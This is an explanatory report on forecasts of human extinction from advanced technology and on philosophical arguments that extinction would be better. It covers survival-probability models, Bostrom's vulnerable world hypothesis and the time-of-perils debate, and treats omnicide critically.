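# Human extinction from advanced technology, and the claim that intelligent life should be removed to prevent harm

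## The two claims and the steps between them

Human extinction is the death or disappearance of every human being. Humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for at least 200,000 years, which gives some assurance about natural hazards but not about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence. Most modern writing on extinction deals with such technologies.

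This report covers two claims. The first is a forecast that advanced technology will probably end humanity within centuries. The second is a judgment that intelligent life causes or contains so much harm that it would be better gone, and in some versions that people ought to bring about its end. Mostly different people defend the two claims. Forecasters tend to want to prevent the extinction they predict, while those who would welcome an empty Earth usually argue from suffering and need no prediction about technology. Still, the claims can seem to form a single argument, because if humanity is going to destroy itself anyway and does great damage in the meantime, an earlier end might seem a small loss.

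### Five premises

Getting from the forecast to that conclusion takes more than it seems to. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Technology will put the power to end humanity within reach of some actor or process.
2. Within centuries, someone will probably use that power, or it will misfire.
3. Continued intelligent life brings more harm than good.
4. Removing intelligent life would prevent that harm.
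5. It is permissible to bring the removal about.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Sotos (2017), a physician, argues directly for both in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. His model has two inputs: how many people, groups or states could end a civilization, and how likely each is to do so in a given year, whether through hatred, folly or a failed safety system. Even with figures he considers optimistic, the model gives a median survival time (the point at which a civilization has a 50% chance of having ended) of decades to centuries. Critics can challenge every part of this with evidence. Far fewer people may ever have the means than Sotos supposes, or defences may improve faster. He treats better defensive technology as the straightforward, though difficult, way to reduce the number of dangerous actors.

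He concludes from his bleak figures that societies should build those defences at the same time as the medical techniques that create the danger. He never mentions removal. This is consistent, because a forecast doesn't support any course of action without a value judgement. A reader who accepts only the two empirical premises expects extinction, but whether she should dread it, be indifferent to it or welcome it depends on how much she values human survival, and neither premise bears on that. The premises alone give her no more reason to prevent extinction than to do anything else. Once she adds the ordinary judgement that the deaths of eight billion people would be dreadful, she has a strong argument for prevention.

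The forecast does affect the case for removal in one way, but it doesn't strengthen that case. If humanity has only a century or two left, removing it now would avert only a century or two of whatever harm it does. The more certain the forecast, the less removal would change. Removal would also prevent fewer good lives, so a short future reduces both the harm averted and the good lost. Anyone who argues for removal from the size of future harm has to assume that humanity would otherwise last a long time, which is close to the opposite of premise 2.

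The claim that continued intelligent life brings more harm than good is of a different kind, because it depends on values as well as facts. The relevant facts include how many animals people keep and in what conditions, how much pain an ordinary life contains, and whether either is likely to change. Two people could agree on all of these and still disagree about the claim because only one of them thinks that a given amount of suffering outweighs the same amount of happiness. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, therefore separates the two kinds of question. He leaves the empirical predictions largely to others and asks what evaluative framework we should apply to them. The philosophers he surveys disagree widely. Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking that the future would be worth having because our descendants might make it very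 good, though Mogensen points out that "might" is much weaker than "will". Todd May thought that human extinction could be morally desirable because of what humans do to animals. Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, holds that coming into existence is always a serious harm, so it would be better if there were no new people and humanity died out as a result.

Premise 4 is partly factual, and seems more so than the other two remaining premises. Wild animals also feel pain, and would go on feeling it after humans were gone. Mogensen notes that a pandemic able to kill all humans would be unlikely to kill off distantly related species. Anyone who wants to prevent suffering in general by removing people would therefore need much more evidence that this would prevent animal suffering. The premise also raises a question that no observation could answer. Preventing harm normally leaves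 somebody better off. If nobody remains, it takes a philosophical argument to show that the absence of suffering is a gain, and for whom.

Even if extinction would be the better outcome, it doesn't follow that anyone may bring it about. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, states the extinctionist position as a comparison of outcomes, on which it is morally better for humans to go extinct than to survive for a very long time. She calls this antinatalism, but that word more often means the view that it is wrong, or at least always regrettable, to bring new people into existence, so pro-extinctionism is a clearer name. A surgeon who killed one healthy patient and used the organs to save five would arguably leave the world with a better balance of lives, yet hardly anyone thinks the surgeon may do it. Mogensen assumes that the goodness of outcomes has some bearing on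 what people ought to do, but not that it is the only thing that does. Someone who accepted every earlier step could still reject this one because of consent, rights or the chance of being mistaken.

### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three outcomes. Human extinction means that no humans are left alive. In a collapse of civilization, the states, economies and technologies that a complex society depends on break down, but people survive, perhaps in large numbers. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

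A case in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) shows how collapse, existential catastrophe and extinction differ. An all-out nuclear war kills most of the population, the survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns. This is a collapse, and because it is permanent it is also an existential catastrophe, but it is not extinction. If the survivors' descendants instead rebuilt within a thousand years and went on to flourish, the war would have caused only a collapse. It would be extinction only if the last survivors died without successors. Greaves also describes an oppressive world government that uses advanced technology to take permanent control. In that future nobody need die early and civilization continues to function, yet most of what people could have hoped for is lost.

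Sotos defines the end of a civilization as the point at which it can no longer communicate with other stars. A long enough collapse would meet that definition even if billions of people survived. He allows that complete extinction could replace this endpoint, but the inputs would then have to change too, because far fewer actors could kill everyone than could wreck an industrial society. His estimate of decades to centuries is therefore for something considerably easier to bring about than extinction, and readers who quote it as a forecast of extinction overstate what it shows.

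Two complications remain in the definitions. One is the meaning of "human". Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but with billions of minds running on computers, copied long before from people and still much like them in psychology. Humanity would be extinct in the biological sense, but many people would not feel that this was the same loss as an extinction that left no such minds. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the meaning of the term, argues that what we take humanity to be depends on what we value about humans, and that our reasons for preventing extinction often vary with it. Mogensen observes that the definitions mostly agree about events in the near future. If everyone died in a war next year, humanity would be extinct under all of them.

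The term "existential catastrophe" is also not neutral. Greaves defines it, roughly, as any event at least about as bad as premature extinction, and she says this works only on the assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She adds "premature" because humanity must end eventually, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, and an ending that late would not be a catastrophe in any sense that should affect decisions. Pro-extinctionists reject her assumption and so cannot use her benchmark, though they too would probably want a word for a permanent tyranny.

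### Going extinct and being extinct

Human extinction, like death, involves both a process and the state that follows it. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including any pain, terror and early death. Being extinct is the state of the world afterwards, when there are no people. Almost everybody, including most pro-extinctionists, agrees that a violent process would be terrible. The disagreement is about the state that follows, which some philosophers regard as an immense loss, some as no loss to anyone, and pro-extinctionists as an improvement.

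Benatar also distinguishes two ways of going extinct. In a killing-extinction, something or someone cuts people's lives short. In a dying-extinction, the only kind Benatar accepts, people live out their lives and no new generation replaces them. If everyone decided tomorrow to have no more children, the species would die out over about 120 years. The last decades would be hard, with nobody young left to grow food or nurse the old, but no one would have killed anyone.

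His distinction shows a weakness in the five-premise argument. The claims about harm concern being extinct, whereas the claim about permissibility concerns the process of becoming extinct, so support for the former does not carry over to the latter. The power described in premises 1 and 2 is also a power to kill. Benatar, perhaps the best-known academic defender of the verdict, rejects killing as a method, and the method he does accept requires no new technology. He would therefore condemn extinction brought about in the way the forecast describes. Only a very small fringe, which has advocated omnicide (the killing of everyone), can combine the forecast and the verdict into a plan. Almost all other pro-extinctionists reject omnicide.

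### A short history

Before the nineteenth century, most people in the West did not think human extinction was possible. They believed that no kind of creature could disappear from creation and that humanity was at the centre of a divine plan. By 1800 the naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species from their remains, and religious belief among the educated weakened later in the century. The claim that humanity should die out appeared soon after people began to accept that it could. According to a historical essay in The Conversation, Arthur Schopenhauer was probably the first to recommend extinction purely to end suffering, with no heavenly reward in view. In 1819 he urged people to spare the next generation the burden of existence, and he accepted that the human race would die out if they listened. Fifty years later his follower Eduard von Hartmann thought this far too modest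 and wanted the whole cosmos to end. Both men held that existence was bad, and their view did not depend on any forecast or on dangerous technology.

The forecast came with the atomic bomb. In 1945, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could go on existing or must inevitably destroy itself. He described walking past St Paul's and the British Museum and picturing them as heaps of rubble with corpses all round. He concluded that the world had to abolish great wars altogether, telling the Lords, "It is not enough to make war rare." Russell was speaking of the destruction of civilization, which is not quite extinction, but in a 1950 Gallup poll, 19% of Americans said that another world war would mean an end to mankind. The online forum LessWrong reproduces a long passage from Russell's speech in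 its entry on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later idea that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

Academic study of the whole class of dangers, rather than nuclear war alone, dates from the 1990s. John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) compared many threats and asked what they had in common. Bostrom then named the class in an early paper, *Existential risks*, which sorted risks by scope and severity and reserved the word "existential" for those both global and terminal. A small research field formed around the idea and has grown considerably in the past decade or so. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter about that field, lists among the field's aims identifying such risks, studying their ethical implications, and developing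 strategies to prevent them. So prevention was part of the programme from the start, as it was for Russell. The verdict returned to academic philosophy separately, in Benatar's 2006 book, through an argument about the harm of being brought into existence that does not depend on nuclear technology.

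## How small yearly risks add up to probable extinction

A forecast that humanity will probably end itself within centuries doesn't need any single year to be very dangerous. A small risk is enough, provided it comes back every year. Call the annual risk p, and suppose that it never changes. Humanity gets through the first year with probability 1 − p. To get through two years it has to survive the first and then the second, so the chances multiply, giving (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance of surviving n years is therefore:

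(1 − p)^n

The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that risk would give humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years, and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Adding up the yearly risks gives the wrong answer over such long periods. Over a thousand years they sum to 100%, but the chance of survival is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

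A risk of 0.1% a year would also have to be recent. If humanity had faced it throughout its 200,000 years, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in 10^86.

Setting the formula equal to one half gives the median survival time. For small risks this is about 0.7/p years, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7. An annual risk of 1% gives about 70 years, 0.1% about 700, and 0.01% about 7,000. If extinction is more likely than not within 500 years, the average annual risk must be about 0.14% or more.

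At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the median time to extinction is about 700 years, but the range around it is wide. One civilization in ten would be gone within about 105 years, and one in ten would last more than 2,300. Growiec and Prettner (2025) use the same constant risk in *The Paradox of Doom* to study how people weigh the future. They give the probability of extinction in year T as (1 − M)^T × M, where M is the yearly risk. This probability is highest at the start and falls from then on. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that a constant risk is "memoryless", meaning the time remaining doesn't depend on the time already elapsed. A civilization that had survived 700 years at 0.1% would have a median of another 700 ahead of it.

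### A model with two inputs

The formula turns an annual risk into a forecast, but it can't supply the annual risk. Sotos builds that from his two inputs: E, the number of actors able to end a civilization, and P, the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. One actor leaves civilization standing for a year with probability 1 − P. All E of them do so with probability (1 − P)^E, and they do so for y years running with probability:

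(1 − P)^(Ey)

The exponent is the number of actor-years. Ten thousand actors over ten years and 100 actors over a thousand years both make 100,000 actor-years, so the formula gives them the same chance of survival. The median survival time is about 0.7/(EP).

In one of his cases, 10,000 actors are capable of ending civilization, and each has a one in 10 million chance of doing so per year. Multiplying the number of actors (E) by the probability for each (P) gives an annual risk of 0.1%. At that rate, the chance that civilization has ended reaches about 1% after 10 years and 50% after about 700. The Stern Review also uses an annual risk of 0.1%, but the match doesn't corroborate either number, since the values of E and P only illustrate the formula.

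To get a more realistic E, he turned to PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. He found about 1.56 million authors of relevant biotechnology papers, of whom about 180,000 had five or more papers to their name. P has no comparable source, because nobody has ever ended a civilization in this way. Simple arithmetic with his formula shows how much depends on it. These are the median survival times for three values of each input:

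| | P = 1 in 10 million | P = 1 in 100 million | P = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 10,000 | 690 years | 6,900 years | 69,000 years |
| E = 180,000 | 39 years | 390 years | 3,900 years |
| E = 1.56 million | 4 years | 44 years | 440 years |

His headline range of decades to centuries lies in the middle of this table, but a different plausible P can give a result far outside it. Experience won't soon show which P is right. If 180,000 people already had the means, ten years without a catastrophe would amount to 1.8 million actor-years. That would practically rule out a P of one in 100,000, but it would hardly help to distinguish one in 10 million from one in a billion. P also depends heavily on the share of people in what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. That share is hard to estimate because these people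 have good reason to hide.

The PubMed figure of 1.56 million comes from an actual count, but it could be too high or too low. A paper may have dozens of authors who each did one narrow part of the work, and publishing five papers doesn't show that someone could bring down an industrial society. But staff in secret state programmes don't publish, and better tools could give the same power to people who have never written a paper. The figure seems much closer to the number of people with some relevant training than to the number who could cause such a collapse.

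Growth in E shortens the forecast considerably. Sotos, who holds P fixed throughout, gives the example of a civilization with a median of 600 years. If E grows by 1% a year, the median falls to about 190, because actor-years accumulate faster and faster. By the time the risk reaches 50%, the number of capable actors has grown about sevenfold. Growth also weakens the effect of making each actor safer. With a constant E, cutting P to a tenth would lengthen the median from 600 years to 6,000. At 1% growth, the same cut would lengthen it only from about 190 years to about 410.

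An earlier paper, Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), implies much longer survival. It argues that every community of organisms that becomes capable of space flight will almost immediately learn to engineer its own biology, and will then destroy itself when an individual misuses that knowledge. According to Sotos, Cooper's model gives a mean survival time of 8,000 years. This is not directly comparable with a median, because a few very long-lived civilizations pull the mean up. If the annual risk is constant, the corresponding median is about 5,500 years. The annual risk is then about 0.0125%, an eighth of the risk in the 10,000-actor case, and the chance of destruction in the next century is a little over 1%. Two models of much the same danger can therefore differ on whether it is likely to end civilization within centuries.

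Cooper and Sotos were both trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. Work on that subject needs an estimate of how long a technological civilization lasts, since this largely determines how many there are to find at any one time. Lemarchand (2010), in *Búsqueda de señales de actividad tecnológica en la galaxia*, a chapter on the search for signals of technological activity, reaches a similar timescale using records of deadly violence, from single deaths in terrorist attacks to the tens of millions killed in the Second World War. The sizes of these events follow a power law, in which larger events become rarer in a regular way. Extending the pattern to still larger events, he concludes that the whole species could annihilate itself within the next few centuries.

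His approach has the advantage of using real deaths, but it assumes that the pattern in those deaths extends to extinction. Killing everyone alive would take an event about a hundred times larger than the largest in the data, and a pattern that holds among wars that people survived may not hold that far beyond them. Lemarchand also estimates that the dangerous stage lasts 200 years. He uses this figure as a minimum lifetime for a technological civilization, not as a forecast of when humanity will end.

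### What the formula assumes

The two-input formula counts every attempt as a success. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the median in the 10,000-actor case would rise from 700 years to 70,000. Defining P as the yearly chance of a successful attempt would allow for this, but P would be even harder to estimate because it would depend on both how often people try and how well defences work.

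People also learn from failed attempts. Suppose the annual risk is 0.1% because somebody makes an attempt every ten years and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. On average, society would see about a hundred failures before the first success. It is hard to believe that laboratories, police forces and hospitals would work the same way after the twentieth failure as before the first. A constant P is most plausible when the first attempt would succeed, because there would be no earlier failures to learn from.

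A model of risk can include learning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, assumes that safety research steadily reduces the hazard. With its chosen values, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so the hazard of operating a system of given capability would halve about every eight months. These values come from fitting the model to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and not from measurements of what safety research has achieved. The paper therefore shows that a model need not assume there is no learning, but it doesn't establish how quickly any real danger will shrink.

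Multiplying the chances also assumes that actors behave independently, but the same war or ideology might drive many of them to act at once. If each actor's average P stayed the same, this would lengthen survival, because several attempts would fall in the same year and a civilization can end only once. In the extreme case, where all 10,000 actors always act together or not at all, the annual risk is one in 10 million instead of one in 1,000. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for a given E and P. But if actors imitate each other, a failed attempt could inspire others, which would raise P itself.

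If the annual risk fell instead of staying constant, extinction might never become probable, however long the future is. For example, if a 0.1% annual risk shrank by a hundredth of its value each year, the yearly risks would add up to only 10% over an unlimited future, leaving about a 90% chance that this danger never ends civilization. Ord states in a footnote that, in general, something whose cumulative hazard stays bounded has some chance of lasting forever. Whether the risk will fall depends on institutions and defences.

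Some dangers don't recur every year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts nuclear war, which threatens humanity for as long as the weapons exist, with the arrival of artificial superintelligence, which might kill everyone but might pose no lasting risk if humanity survived it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes the same distinction mathematically. Its "state hazard" grows with the time spent at each level of capability, while its "step hazard" comes with each gain in capability, regardless of how fast development goes.

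Treating a one-off danger as a yearly one can greatly distort a forecast. If humanity faces a single transition with a 10% chance of killing everyone, its chance of surviving that danger is 90%, whether the forecast covers 100 years or 10,000. Reading the 10% as a risk per century would put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about one in 38,000. According to the essay, some suspected dangers may also not exist. For example, nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, but if it isn't, humanity doesn't face a new risk from it each year.

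Sotos's figures are for the loss of interstellar communication, not for extinction. If only one in a hundred of the actors who could cause that loss could also kill everyone, the median time to extinction in his 10,000-actor case would be 70,000 years, not 700. The median might be longer still, because a collapse would destroy many of the laboratories and skills that made the actors dangerous. E would drop, perhaps to nearly zero, and stay low until an advanced society had recovered.

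### When the annual risk is unknown

The calculations so far assume that the annual risk is a single known number, but nobody knows it. Averaging the plausible values and putting that average into the formula gives the wrong answer, sometimes by a very large margin.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%. The chance of surviving 500 years is about 0.7% at the higher rate and 99.5% at the lower one, so the overall chance is their average, about 50%. Using the average annual risk, about 0.5%, would wrongly give about 8%. The gap widens with time. Over 10,000 years, the correct method gives about 45%, while the average rate gives practically zero.

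Using the average rate gives the wrong answer because it applies the same 0.5% risk in year 400 as in year 1. If humanity still exists in year 400, the high rate was probably never the true one. A century of survival would cut the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to about 27%, and five centuries would cut it to under 1%. The best estimate of the annual risk would therefore fall, even though the world had become no safer. Ord describes this as a change "in the observer, not in the object being observed".

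The effect of uncertainty about the yearly risk depends on how likely very low rates are. Ord considers a rate that could lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K, with every value equally likely. The average chance of surviving t years is then (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt). Over long periods this comes close to 1/(Kt), which falls far more slowly than the chance of survival under any constant risk. If the maximum is 1% a year, the median time to extinction is about 160 years, compared with about 140 at the average rate of 0.5%. This kind of uncertainty hardly affects forecasts for the next century or two, but it greatly affects forecasts over thousands of years. If there is a substantial chance that the rate is tiny, it also makes a great difference within a few centuries.

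The decline is also slow only if rates arbitrarily close to zero are possible. Ord shows that if the risk is certain to be at least some minimum, the probability of survival eventually falls exponentially again, at that minimum rate. In the two-rate example, the minimum is 0.001% a year. Extinction would still become probable at that rate, but only after about 70,000 years.

Published estimates of the annual risk of extinction differ enough to greatly change the odds of long-term survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the Stern Review's 0.1% is too high by a factor of at least ten. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, compared with less than one in 22,000 using the Stern figure alone. Both estimates assume a constant risk, so neither would hold for long if new technology raises it.

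Sotos remarks that variation between actors lowers survival, which can seem to contradict the effect of uncertainty about the annual risk. If a civilization has two capable actors, each with a 10% chance of ending it this year, its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one has a 20% chance and the other none, the average is still 10%, but the chance of survival is 80%. Both results are correct. A civilization has to survive all of its actors, so the chances of surviving each one are multiplied. But it has only one true annual risk, so someone who doesn't know whether that is 1% or 0.001% has to average the survival chances under each. Variation between actors also has a much smaller effect. If a single actor carried the entire risk in the 10,000-actor case, the chance of surviving a year would fall by less than one in a million.

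Economists encountered the same mathematics when deciding how much weight to give distant benefits. A discount rate shrinks the value of a future sum the same way an annual risk shrinks the chance of survival. Ord credits Martin Weitzman with showing in 1998 that uncertainty about a constant rate makes the effective rate decline over time. Penn State's teaching page *Uncertainty Lowers the Discount Rate* gives figures that match a payment of $1,000 due in a century. The payment is worth $369.71 today at 1% and $1.15 at 7%, an average of about $185. At the average rate of 4%, it is worth only $19.80.

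Growiec and Prettner argue that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it, because a future that may never come counts for less. But their model assumes a single constant risk, so the weight given to later generations shrinks exponentially. Someone unsure whether the risk is high or very low has to give the distant future far more weight than the average risk would suggest, because much of its expected value comes from the cases where the risk is low.

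Differences in risk between civilizations affect survival estimates in the same way as uncertainty about the risk to one civilization. Sotos calculates that, among civilizations with the same median survival time, only about one in 10^24 would remain after 80 times that period, because the number halves each time. He suggests that losses on this scale could account for Robin Hanson's "Great Filter", whatever obstacle keeps the galaxy from filling with visible civilizations. But the figure assumes that all the civilizations have the same median. If just 1% of them had a median a hundred times longer, about 0.6% of the original number would still exist at that point. Ord calls this effect "winnowing", because the fragile members of a mixed population disappear first and the death rate among the rest declines.

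Some later work on the search for alien signals drops the assumption of a constant annual risk. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) assumes instead that a technological signal's remaining life expectancy is proportional to its age. It shows that signal lifetimes then follow a power law, which makes very long lifetimes much more common than they would be under a constant annual risk. Nobody has observed an alien signal, so we have no lifetimes to check either assumption against.

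## Whether the danger is permanent or will pass

A yearly risk adds up to near-certain extinction only if it stays high. Suppose the risk is 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year. If it never changes, humanity has about one chance in five billion of lasting 10,000 years. If it falls to 0.1% a century after the first two centuries, the chance is about 58%. The first two centuries are equally dangerous in both cases, so the long-term forecast depends almost entirely on the level of risk after that.

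Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to expect the danger to last as long as people keep inventing things under roughly the present political order. According to the rival "time of perils" hypothesis, extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody has been especially careful. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

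Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. Other physicists would have had the same idea, and telling them why they should keep quiet would have spread it further. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students shut out of the field would have tried to guess the reason. Once the method was public, some people would have used it out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance.

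The formal hypothesis is that continued invention makes devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. First, states can't monitor people well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few want to cause destruction (the "apocalyptic residual").

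Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual and that no punishment would deter them. That is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. But he estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only about 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to thousands. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. In Sotos's model, by contrast, making each actor half as dangerous would double the median survival time, though this only delays the end if the danger is permanent.

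### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization. No single attacker has to be able to end civilization, because hundreds of people acting separately could each destroy a city. A technology that was much harder to use would also qualify if one successful attack killed billions.

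In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have ordinary reasons to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". From the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have expected to suffer fairly little damage. Each government would then have had reason to attack simply because it feared the other would.

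Type-2b vulnerabilities involve a great many actors who each gain by doing a little damage. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause or prevent such a disaster. Sotos's model leaves out this danger because it counts only actors who could each end civilization alone.

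A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk in a technology that well-meaning people decide to use after ordinary checks. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" case, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts the planet into strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954, the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom remarks that it was lucky that they were right.

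### How much the hypothesis claims

The devastation in the hypothesis is far short of extinction. Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, a 15% death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but about 6.8 billion people would survive. Bostrom chose a low threshold because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify measures such as mass surveillance, and the destruction of whole regions might be enough. He mentions a stricter version that concerns existential catastrophe, but his paper is mostly about the weaker one. Someone could accept the weaker version and still think extinction unlikely.

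He calls even the weaker version an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is also conditional, and he discusses four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. Some vulnerabilities also end without these measures, when someone invents an affordable defence or a society loses the ability to make the weapon. Others might never end, because no defence is possible.

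Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis, a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. He deliberately doesn't make it the exact negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, and he sees a range of positions between the two. Both can be true, since a world that repeatedly lost 15% of its people might never lose its civilization.

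In a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the related claim, then popular in the technology industry, that small groups can do more and more damage. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as an assault rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Hanson also worries that planning around extreme and unlikely cases makes for bad policy, because one could find equally extreme cases in which stronger government is the danger.

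Hanson's point counts against a gradual slide towards easy nukes, but it has less bearing on a black ball, which would break suddenly from any earlier trend. Nielsen imagines a planet whose carbon dioxide atmosphere smothers ordinary fires and whose sands are grains of magnesium. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that would spread across the sands and consume everything in its path. They would have no record of past fires to warn them. But the example doesn't make black balls any more probable on Earth, because it depends on conditions Nielsen invented.

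### A fragile world without attackers

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) argues that civilization might collapse by default even if no single technology would destroy it. Useful technologies tend to depend on one another, so accumulating them could itself be dangerous. A family farm once needed workers, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours if one of these failed. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized chips and remote servers, and a fault in any of them can affect many farms at once.

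If a system needs all of its N components, and each fails independently with probability F₁, F₂ and so on, the chance that the system fails is:

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)...(1 − F_N)

The same compounding formula applies here, with components in place of years. If each component has a 1% chance of failing, a system with three components fails about 3% of the time, and a system with a hundred fails about 63% of the time. Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

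He accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of three assumptions is false. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, must keep becoming more efficient at the expense of resilience. Economic growth must not make resources so abundant that backups are easy to afford. Finally, weaknesses must remain hard to find, so that some failures still come as a surprise. He regards this last assumption as particularly critical.

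The formula also exaggerates the danger wherever backups exist. If each of the hundred components had an independent backup that was just as reliable, the system's chance of failure would drop from 63% to about 1%. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be, but argues that designers prepare for the faults they expect, and that cost-cutting removes whatever would have helped with the others. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that collapse is close to certain. Collapse is also not the same as extinction. It would destroy much of the complexity that caused it, although enormous numbers of people might die if they could no longer grow food without that complexity.

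If Manheim is right, better policing won't make the world safe, since there is nobody to catch.

### The time of perils

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined intelligent life on many planets discovering science and quickly gaining the power to alter its world. In his account, some civilizations limit what may be done and survive the time of perils, while others perish. Derek Parfit's related idea, the "hinge of history", is that we live at an especially influential time. Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and agrees with Sagan that humanity has grown powerful without becoming "commensurately wise".

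Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is compatible with a time of perils that ends. The hypothesis concerns what happens if civilization stays in the semi-anarchic condition, and the perils might end because civilization leaves that condition.

Many writers think both that existential risk is very high this century and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that a higher risk does not make prevention more valuable unless the risk later falls, because a permanently high risk leaves little future to save.

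To see why, suppose that every century of human life has the same value and that the risk of extinction is always 20% a century. If humanity survives this century, it will last about five centuries on average, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of getting those five centuries, which is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk is always 2%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but humanity would then last about fifty centuries on average, so the cut is again worth a tenth of a century.

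If the risk is instead 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century from then on, the same cut in this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries, or 160 times as much. If the later risk is 1%, the cut is worth only 1.6 centuries. The dangerous period also has to be short for the cut to be worth so much. If it lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth only 0.4 centuries even with a later risk of 0.1%, because humanity would probably not survive to see the safe period. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on safety makes sense for her if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year she is almost certain to die whatever she does.

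Anyone who believes both that the risk is high and that reducing it has enormous value must therefore also believe that the risk will soon fall steeply. Thorstad notes that people usually think the risk is high because new technology is powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise further as technology improves. He considers three reasons why it might fall instead.

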